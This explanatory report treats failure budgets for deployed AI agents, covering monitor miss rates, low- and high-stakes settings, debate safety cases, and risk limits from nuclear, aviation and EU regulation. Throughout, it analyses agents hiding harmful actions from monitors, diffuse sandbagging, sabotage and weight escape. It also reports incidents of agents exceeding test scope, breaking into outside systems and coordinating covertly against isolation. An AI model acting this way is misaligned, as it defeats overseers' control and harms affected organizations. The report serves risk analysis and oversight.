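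**0 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0 undetected failures**

when the true number is still 20. If the training also turned 30 of the 80 caught failures into ones that the monitor misses, 50 a day would go undetected, and the records would look just as good.

If the model learns the general lesson, the number of hidden failures will also fall from 20. But Højmark and colleagues expect this to happen less often in models that seek reward, because these may learn only what auditors reward in one setting. They cite earlier experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

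A company can protect its measurements by keeping one group of audits out of training. These audits should use different reviewers and methods from the ones that supply the training cases. But if the company discards one model after another until one passes, it is selecting for the ability to pass, even though no model trained on those audits.

### Setting a budget for agents that adapt

The average miss rate on ordinary work can greatly understate what an adaptive agent could get away with. Suppose the invented company's monitor misses 10% of one kind of harmful action and 60% of another. If 80 of the daily failures are of the first kind and 20 of the second, 8 + 12 = 20 go undetected, for an average miss rate of 20%. An agent that took all 100 harmful actions where checking was weakest would leave 60 undetected, with the same monitor and the same reviewers. Against such an agent, the company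 should calculate

**expected undetected failures ≤ harmful actions attempted × highest miss rate**

Moving audits to where misses are most likely lowers the highest miss rate. Das and colleagues' policies do something similar, because liars always choose the most tempting category and adding audits elsewhere doesn't reduce the value of the most tempting lie.

To find the highest miss rate, the company needs worst-case tests, in which skilled people or AI models play a hostile agent and try to get harmful actions past the checks. The checks must run within the real audit budget, or the test will make them look better than they are. Unlike an ordinary behavior test, a worst-case test still works if the deployed model can recognize tests. But the result depends on the testers' skill, so the company should repeat the test for each new model and leave a margin for weaknesses that a more capable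 agent might find.

The failure budget then needs two measured rates. The rate from ordinary traffic is suitable for honest mistakes, and the worst-case rate for misuse and misalignment. The company could also promise to stop every copy as soon as it catches one deliberate attempt. If the miss rate is *m* and each attempt has an independent chance of getting caught, the average number of harmful actions that get through before the first catch is

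**m ÷ (1 − m)**

This is 0.25 at a miss rate of 20%, 1.5 at 60% and 9 at 90%. Stopping at the first catch can therefore keep the count low even with a mediocre monitor, but not if the agent has found a complete blind spot, because the monitor will never catch it there. The formula also doesn't account for how much harm each action does, so even a low count can be unacceptable if one action is enough to destroy the company's data.

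## When does a small tolerated failure rate become catastrophic?

The same failure rate can be harmless in one deployment and catastrophic in another, because the damage one action can do depends on where the agent works and what it can access. *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), an essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, contains the usual version of this distinction.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

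Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about an AI system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, retraining changes its behavior before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can cause irreversible harm that good average behavior afterwards can't undo.

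The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most harm that a single decision can do. The second, *k*, is the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions. Their product, ρ*k*, is the total damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, and the setting is low-stakes only if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake. Given a perfect training signal, the total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, should then stay within a fixed multiple of

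**ρ × k × √T**

After 100 times as many decisions, this limit on total loss is only ten times higher, so the limit on average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians have proved such limits only for models simpler than neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but can't prove it.

A deployment can be high-stakes even if each mistake is cheap. Suppose no single action in the invented company can cost more than $5,000, and the company retrains its agents once a day. Then *k*, the number of actions between retrainings, is 1,000,000, and ρ*k* is $5 billion. The company would lose that much if every action in a day went wrong and cost the full $5,000, which is unlikely but not absurd when all the agents are copies of one model. If the company could notice trouble and stop every agent within a minute, or about 700 actions, it could lose at most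 about $3.5 million.

People can also misjudge which setting they are in. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. A mistake that stays inside a simulation does almost no harm, but the internet connection allowed these mistakes to have effects outside it. AISI no longer leaves access on by default.

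### A safety case that tolerates some errors

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, AISI researchers Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety argument that accepts some errors from the start. They consider an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

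Even if this works, it only limits the agent's errors to a small share ε of its actions. The safety case therefore also needs the claim that an agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

The proposed deployment supports that claim. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and produces something like a research paper. A separately trained checker then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Staff reset the data center before the next run.

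Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if the agent had chosen its errors carefully. They then argue that successful sabotage would need at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

The size of *Z* matters enormously. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 1 in 10,000 is bad, so that an average run contains one. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is:

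| Bad actions needed (*Z*) | Chance in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million |

With *Z* = 1, the company has a saboteur in most runs at the same error rate that looked very safe in the last row. The resets also matter, because an agent that could carry its progress across ten runs would average ten bad actions in total and have a 54% chance of reaching ten.

Assuming that errors are independent may understate the company's risk. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average, and its attack would succeed in the tenth run. An average of one error per run guarantees only that at most one run in ten contains ten errors. To get from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9 million, the company needs evidence that the agent doesn't concentrate its errors in a few runs, which a misaligned agent has every reason to do.

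Buhl and colleagues list other ways the claim could fail. Training continues during deployment, so the agent may become capable enough to do the same damage with fewer actions. The agent might also interfere with the reset. Copies of the agent might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what an identical system will do.

The researchers acknowledge that the whole argument is weak with current techniques and doesn't work in high-stakes settings, which probably include those of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope to extend it by running debates on proposed actions before the agent carries them out. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes on severe errors, in which case the remaining mistakes would mostly be minor. A company would have to test whether errors are distributed this way.

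### What repetition does to a small rate

If one bad action is enough, the company needs to know the chance that it never happens. Suppose each action has a probability *p* of being catastrophic and getting past every check. The chance that *n* independent actions are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

**chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The invented company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, or 365 million a year.

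| Catastrophic actions that get through | Chance in a day | Chance in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 31% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 270 |
| 2.7 in 10 trillion | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

At a million actions a day, a failure rate of one in a million means one failure a day on average. That rate is excellent if each failure costs $5,000, because the company would hardly notice the loss. But if a single failure would destroy the company, the same rate means it would survive for only about a day on average.

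To keep the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, the company needs a rate of about 2.7 in 10 trillion, 3.65 million times lower than one in a million. A monitor that catches 80% of catastrophic actions reduces the rate by a factor of five. Nearly all the remaining improvement has to come from the agent or from limits on what it can do.

Nor could the company confirm such a rate by watching. By the rule of three, it would need about 11 trillion actions without a catastrophe, which is 30,000 years of traffic. More agents wouldn't help, because a company with ten times the traffic would collect evidence ten times faster but would also need a rate ten times lower. For any amount of traffic, the wait is roughly

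**years without a catastrophe = 3 ÷ tolerated chance per year**

Even a tolerated chance of 1 in 100 a year would take 300 years to confirm.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A company that bases its budget on an average failure rate assumes it will survive long enough to benefit from the average. If it accepts a 1% chance of ruin each year, it has a 39% chance of ruin within 50 years, and good results in other years can't make up for ruin.

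Retraining can't undo some failures either. Buhl and colleagues list an agent escaping from its data center as one threat. If an agent copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server the developer doesn't control, the developer can't retrain that copy. It can retrain the copies it still has to prevent another escape, but that helps only if the first escape was survivable.

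Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately for this kind of internal use. The distinction is sensible because a company can respond to a reversible failure after it happens, so late detection has some value. Only checks that run beforehand can help with an irreversible failure.

### Failures that happen together

Some failures do far more harm in combination than separately. A limit of 20 failures a day doesn't account for this, because it counts 20 failures as 20 times as bad as one.

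In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents worked together toward goals that none could have achieved alone. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 700 agents isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board.

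That is close to the scenario that would defeat the debate safety case, which works only if each run is isolated. It also shows why judging agents one record at a time is weak. A message from one agent to another might do no harm by itself, so an auditor who saw only that message could reasonably clear it.

But correlation doesn't always make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose catastrophic actions get through once a day on average. If they are independent, at least one occurs on 63% of days. If a shared flaw causes them in bursts of 100, a burst occurs on about 1% of days. When a single action is enough to ruin the company, it survives longer on average if the actions come in bursts. When ruin takes 100 such actions on the same day, independent failures would practically never cause it, but bursts would cause it within a few months. An overseer therefore has to know how many failures a disaster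 requires to tell whether a correlation like the one in the banks' worst years raises or lowers the risk.

### Harm that arrives before anyone notices

Christiano's definition includes the delay *k* because even modest failures become serious if they continue long enough.

Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests in four incidents. The last to be discovered happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, so for at least six months the company could neither warn the affected party nor fix whatever had gone wrong.

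In the invented company, suppose a faulty update raises undetected failures from 20 to 60 a day. If the company finds out after a week, there have been 280 extra failures. If it takes six months, there have been about 7,200, which cost $36 million at $5,000 each. The daily budget is the same in both cases, so the company also needs a limit on how long a breach can last before someone discovers it.

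How quickly a failure must be caught depends on how soon it can cause harm. A weekly audit is soon enough to catch a wrong entry in next month's schedule, but an attacker may need only minutes to use a stolen password. A monitor that catches 95% of such thefts the next morning may be less useful than one that catches 60% before the agent sends anything.

### Small harms that add up unseen

Decisions that are each low-stakes can still have high stakes together. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate step by step without any single step looking like a crisis.

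Research is especially exposed to this. Buhl and colleagues worry that an agent could fill its papers with misleading but technically true statements, which debate might not catch. Anthropic's risk report has a separate section on "diffuse sandbagging", the spread-out form of deliberate underperformance.

Suppose the invented company asks an agent to measure how much its monitor misses. The agent makes 200 small choices along the way, such as which cases to include and how to treat the ambiguous ones, and each choice lowers the measured miss rate by half a percent of its value. A true miss rate of 20% then comes out as

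**20% × 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3%**

The company concludes that about seven failures a day go undetected, when 20 do. Each choice alone would move the result from 20% to 19.9%, which few auditors would flag. An agent that has learned to favor welcome results would have the same effect without intending it.

Auditing more individual actions won't help much here, because each action really is minor. Someone has to check the overall result, for instance by having a separate team repeat the measurement from the raw records and compare the two answers.

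### More agents, and more powerful ones

A limit expressed as a rate lets the number of failures grow with the number of agents. Suppose the company achieves its 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in the first year, then doubles its traffic every year while the failure rate per action stays the same. By the tenth year, the annual chance is about 5%. The chance over the decade is about 10%, compared with 0.1% if traffic had stayed constant.

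More capable agents raise the harm from each failure, which is harder to see in a company's records. AISI's tests of hacking ability show how quickly this can happen. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had solved a much harder one, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. The new network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results of individual runs:

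| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. AISI had spent five months on the network and had expected it to hold for much longer. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off and no defenders responding, and a setup error gave them more starting access than AISI intended. The result therefore measures what an agent might be able to do if its safeguards failed, rather than what a member of the public could do with these models.

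Suppose a company replaces agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol with agents based on GPT-6.2 Astra and finds that the new agents overstep their instructions at the same rate. The company may have judged the setting low-stakes because a secure network would stop an agent that went too far. It can't assume that judgment holds for the new model.

Current assessments of the worst risks also depend heavily on models' limited capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low mainly because those models could do only so much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage from an earlier generation, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible.

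The protection that limited capability provides can run out before anyone is sure that it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looks at AI systems that speed up AI research. It agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company whose failure budget relies on limited capability should therefore suspend that budget whenever it adopts a new model, until someone has tested what the model can do.

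### When the average misleads

Averages work well when losses are similar in size, but badly when a few failures do most of the harm, as in a heavy-tailed distribution.

Suppose the invented company's failures still cost $5,000 on average, but the chance that a failure costs more than *x* dollars is

**(455 ÷ x)^1.1, for any x above 455**

Under this rule, half of all failures cost less than about $850, while the worst 1% cause roughly two-thirds of the total harm. With 7,300 undetected failures a year, the company's expected annual loss is $36.5 million. But it loses less than that in about nine years out of ten, and in a typical year the average cost per failure is only about $3,000. In one year out of a hundred, the worst failure costs more than $97 million.

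A company that sets its budget from a few typical years will underestimate the cost of failures and do too little checking. The exponent of 1.1 is invented, but small changes in it matter a great deal. If it is 1 or below, the average cost is infinite, and the company's calculated average would tend to keep rising as its records got longer. A company would need records of many very large failures to estimate the real exponent, and it will usually have them only if it has already been unlucky.

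One remedy is to cap the largest loss. If spending limits and separate accounts kept any failure from costing more than $1 million, the average would fall to about $2,900 and the company could bear the worst failure in any year. It could then estimate its average from ordinary records.

### Should anyone budget for a catastrophe?

Overseers can't always cap the loss, and people disagree about what to do when they can't. Some argue that even catastrophic failures need a maximum tolerated probability above zero, such as the 1 in 10,000 a year used above. No useful agent has zero chance of causing disaster, and a company that refuses to name a number still tolerates some failure rate, as the EU did with its spending errors. A number also helps the company decide how much to spend on safeguards. If a catastrophe would cost $5 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a safeguard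 that halves the chance is worth $2.5 million a year.

Nobody can check the 1 in 10,000 figure. After ten years without a catastrophe, the company could rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 26%. Anyone who claims 1 in 10,000 is relying on an argument, usually written by the people with the most to gain from deployment. The $5 billion figure makes sense only if someone could pay for the harm, which isn't true if many people die. Christiano wrote that researchers know how to define the low-stakes part of the alignment problem but don't quite know how to formulate catastrophes, and it is hard to set a limit on something without a clear definition of it.

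Opponents of any such budget conclude that the company should either make the action impossible or wait. Benton (2026) comes close to the case for waiting in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety, and that without much more preparation, humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than people. Benton is writing about a whole industry, but a single company faces a smaller version of the same choice.

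Not knowing the true failure rate strengthens the case for blocking an action. Suppose that removing the agents' access to the backups costs the company $1 million a year in lost convenience, and that losing the backups would cost $5 billion. Blocking access is worthwhile if the annual chance of losing the backups through an agent's action is above 1 in 5,000. The company would need 15,000 years without such a loss to show that the chance was lower, so it should block access now.

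But "impossible" usually means "very unlikely". Anthropic's models reached the internet from tests that were supposed to have no connection, and OpenAI's agents found a way around their isolation. A barrier has a failure rate too:

**chance of catastrophe = chance that the barrier fails × chance that the agent then acts**

If a permission system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing unnoticed in a given year, and the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of taking the forbidden action in such a year, the annual risk is 1 in 10,000. The risk still needs a finite limit, but the permission system makes a low limit easier to defend, because engineers can attack a copy of the system thousands of times in an afternoon, while establishing so low a risk by watching an agent would take about 30,000 years.

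Multiplying the chance that the barrier fails by the chance that the agent then acts doesn't work if the agent causes the failure. A clumsy agent has to wait for someone to misconfigure the system, but one that can break into a hardened network may create the opening itself. An agent that does this has probably already decided to act, so the second probability is close to 1, and the first depends on the agent's skill and how long it keeps trying. Successful attacks on a copy of the system would show that the barrier was inadequate, but failed attacks would be little evidence of what a stronger model could do.

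Delay can also do harm. Patients may go without a treatment that an agent could have helped to find, and a less careful competitor may deploy first. Waiting reduces the risk only if someone uses the time to improve the safeguards. Unless the company plans to wait forever, it also has to name a level of risk it would accept.

A company therefore can't avoid a finite limit, as supporters of one argue, but it should treat the limit as a condition for deployment rather than an allowance to use up. A year without a catastrophe doesn't justify granting riskier permissions the next year. If the company can easily block the dangerous action, it should do so without waiting for an estimate of the failure rate. If the agent would be useless without that action, and a clean record is the only evidence of safety, the case for delaying deployment is much stronger than the case for a budget.

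## What levels of risk have regulators and AI companies accepted?

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works publish numerical limits on how often a disaster may happen, and companies have to show in advance that they meet these limits. AI companies mostly describe the risk they accept in words rather than numbers.

### Nuclear plants and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for a reactor to suffer core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Core damage means that the fuel overheats badly enough to start breaking down. It may hurt nobody, because the containment building can still hold in the radioactive material. The goal for a large early release of that material is no more than about once in 100,000 years. Both figures are based on a 1986 policy that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people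 nearby already face.

Engineers estimate the rate by tracing every sequence of failures that could damage the core. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then all fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore cooling in one in ten of those cases. The chance of core damage from this sequence is

**1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000 a year**

The engineers then add up the estimated rates of all the sequences. The total can be far too low if they overlook a single cause of several failures. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out backup power to several reactors, and three cores melted. Together with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that makes five damaged cores in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors ran under other countries' rules, but the record gives little reason to think calculated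 rates are too pessimistic.

The NRC also uses the figure to judge changes. It normally refuses an owner's request to relax a requirement if the change would raise the core damage rate by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. An AI company could apply the same test to each new permission it gives an agent, if it could estimate the increase in risk.

For aircraft, the US limit is one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent the plane from flying on and landing safely, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. Regulators reached it by dividing up a total:

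1. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, which left one per billion hours for each.

The figure of 100 is a round-number guess. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures could meet the limit for each and still be ten times as dangerous as intended.

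Manufacturers show compliance by analyzing how parts fail and in what combinations. They must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. They don't have to calculate a failure probability for software, because nobody can demonstrate one that low by testing. Regulators instead require strict methods for writing, reviewing and testing the code. The field with the most famous numerical limit therefore doesn't apply it to software, the component that most resembles an AI model.

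### The UK's bands for individual risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For risks in between, a company may carry on only if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Operators of the most dangerous sites must make that case in writing, and inspectors examine it.

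The "reasonably practicable" test is stricter than the marginal rule. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, a British employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The law doesn't set a ratio, but suppose the limit is three to one. At the invented AI company, catching 90 failures a day instead of 80 costs $10,000 for each extra failure caught and prevents $5,000 of harm. The company would not do this under the marginal rule, but would have to under the British test, because the cost is only twice the benefit. It could still refuse to go from 90 to 95, where each extra failure caught costs $70,000.

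*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, suggests that a developer might use the same test to justify deploying a system despite some remaining risk. In the UK, however, that argument normally applies only to risks below the unacceptable level.

Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people are exposed. A 1 in a million risk of death per year is broadly acceptable for someone living near a factory. If an AI model exposed a billion users to the same risk, about 1,000 of them would die each year.

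### Limits that tighten faster than harm grows

For this reason some regulators also limit how often an accident may kill many people at once. The Netherlands long used a strict version for chemical plants. The yearly chance of an accident that kills *N* or more people, for *N* of at least 10, should be no higher than

**0.001 ÷ N²**

An event that causes ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times less likely, whereas a proportional limit would require it to be only ten times less likely.

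| Deaths in one accident | Simple proportion | Dutch criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

The difference is just as large for financial losses. The hypothetical company tolerates 7,300 undetected failures a year at $5,000 each. It would tolerate a $5 million failure about seven times a year if the tolerated rate fell in proportion to cost, but only about once every 137 years under the square rule.

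Supporters of the square rule argue that a disaster does more damage than the same number of separate deaths, because it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. Critics reply that 1,000 deaths in separate accidents matter as much as 1,000 in one disaster, and that the rule can divert money from measures that would save more lives. For AI, the rule also has the advantage of keeping the average loss finite. If losses instead followed a simple proportion at every size, the average would have no upper limit, which is the problem with heavy-tailed losses.

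Countries disagree widely about the right figure. Britain's HSE has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening at a single site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch figure for 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter. The two aren't fully comparable, since a British company below the limit must still reduce the risk further, while Dutch authorities could accept a risk above their figure if they justified it.

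### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

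The Code's rules on accepting risk, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, work as follows:

1. For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself.
2. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
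3. It adds a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests fail to bring out its full abilities, or someone gets around the safeguards.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. It sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A serious incident or a near miss can require an update.

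The EU has never agreed on a tolerable error rate for its own spending, and its Code sets no maximum probability or amount of harm from AI. Companies choose the level of risk themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they choose in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is only partial protection, because a company can still revise its framework as long as it records what it changed and why.

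### How the EU has applied the rules

The Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100.

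Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on August 24. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The main test concerns the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission also asked about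 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. On the record, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, a company could take its largest risks before release, when the Act doesn't apply, although the voluntary Code also covers development.

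The Commission hasn't yet ruled on whether the risk in these cases was acceptable. According to an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff who can verify compute use and test results.

### How AI companies state the risk they accept

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for dangerous capabilities. All three use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

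| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks | How it describes acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None since version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026) | Overall ratings in risk reports, such as "low" |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Defined partly by the expected harm itself, but without a figure |

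*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds. None of them includes a probability.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy set capability levels and required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0 changed the policy substantially. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, relies heavily on regular risk reports and includes rules for outside review. Reports allow a fuller argument than a simple threshold, but their risk ratings are hard to interpret. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", readers couldn't tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

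OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so its phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean a chance of 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million. Because of this omission, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

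In August 2026, OpenAI applied its threshold cautiously, responding to uncertainty without waiting for proof of danger. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in its upcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may make the rules stricter, but it also shows how easily a company can change its own limit as a model reaches it.

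Capability thresholds also measure only part of the risk. A highly capable model behind strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one that anyone can download. And companies with different thresholds can treat the same model differently. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes them for choosing different baselines. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, it rises with every release. Ten successive models that each add an apparently acceptable 10% would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level.

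### Proposals for numerical limits

Anterola and colleagues want companies to share minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. For misuse, they start from the expected harm of each kind of attack:

**expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

One way to estimate the harm a model adds is to subtract the harm that would happen without AI from the harm expected with the model, add up these differences across kinds of harm and adjust for how widely the company releases the model. Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million. Limiting access to vetted customers might cut the added harm to a quarter, or $40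 million, while letting anyone download the model might double it to $320 million.

The paper's own figures are illustrative, and its researchers concluded that there was too little evidence on biological weapons to set any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they propose a limit based on whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond the previous trend, because there is no single path from automated research to harm.

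Anterola and colleagues note that acts in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage. The definitions set no maximum probability. HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 a year applies to accidents of nearly the same size. If a regulator applied that figure to each of six AI companies, it would be accepting roughly one such disaster every 830 years across all six.

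### Objections to numbers, and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for a misaligned model. Even the size of present harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised cybercrime by 0.5% would therefore cause between $500 million and $5 billion of extra harm. If a company had set a limit of $1 billion, the harm could be half its limit or five times its limit.

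The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. That is a good reason to state a limit, though it doesn't improve the estimate. Where the estimate's interval crosses the limit, as it does here, the company should have to gather better evidence or add safeguards before release.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that the severity of extinction and similar harms appears infinite, so any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss. A regulator can avoid this calculation by setting a frequency for an earlier event. The NRC does this for core damage, which comes before most of the public harm. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often a model escapes from a test environment. Escapes are also more common than catastrophes, so people can count them.

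A number can also look more certain than it is. In 1975 a study for the NRC estimated such a low chance of a deadly reactor accident that its summary compared the risk to that of a meteorite strike. Reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had also identified small leaks combined with operators' mistakes as a major danger, which is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island. The calculation was more useful for finding weak points than for its final figure. Describing risk in words isn't clearly better, because a rating of "low" hides the same uncertainty and gives reviewers less to criticize.

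Companies can manipulate numbers too. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, so its overall probability is about 1 in 3,100. If the company lowers each estimate to 15%, the overall probability falls to about 1 in 13,200, although few reviewers could prove any single estimate wrong. The company could also divide one danger into ten scenarios, each just under the limit. A regulator can counter this division by limiting the total risk, and the Code already requires companies to judge overall risk. Preventing companies from lowering the estimates is harder, and probably requires someone else to make them.

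Capability thresholds can also be manipulated. Companies often rely on private tests that outsiders can't repeat, according to Anterola and colleagues. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. When a company publishes a number with its assumptions, outsiders can at least see what the company changed.

### Who should decide?

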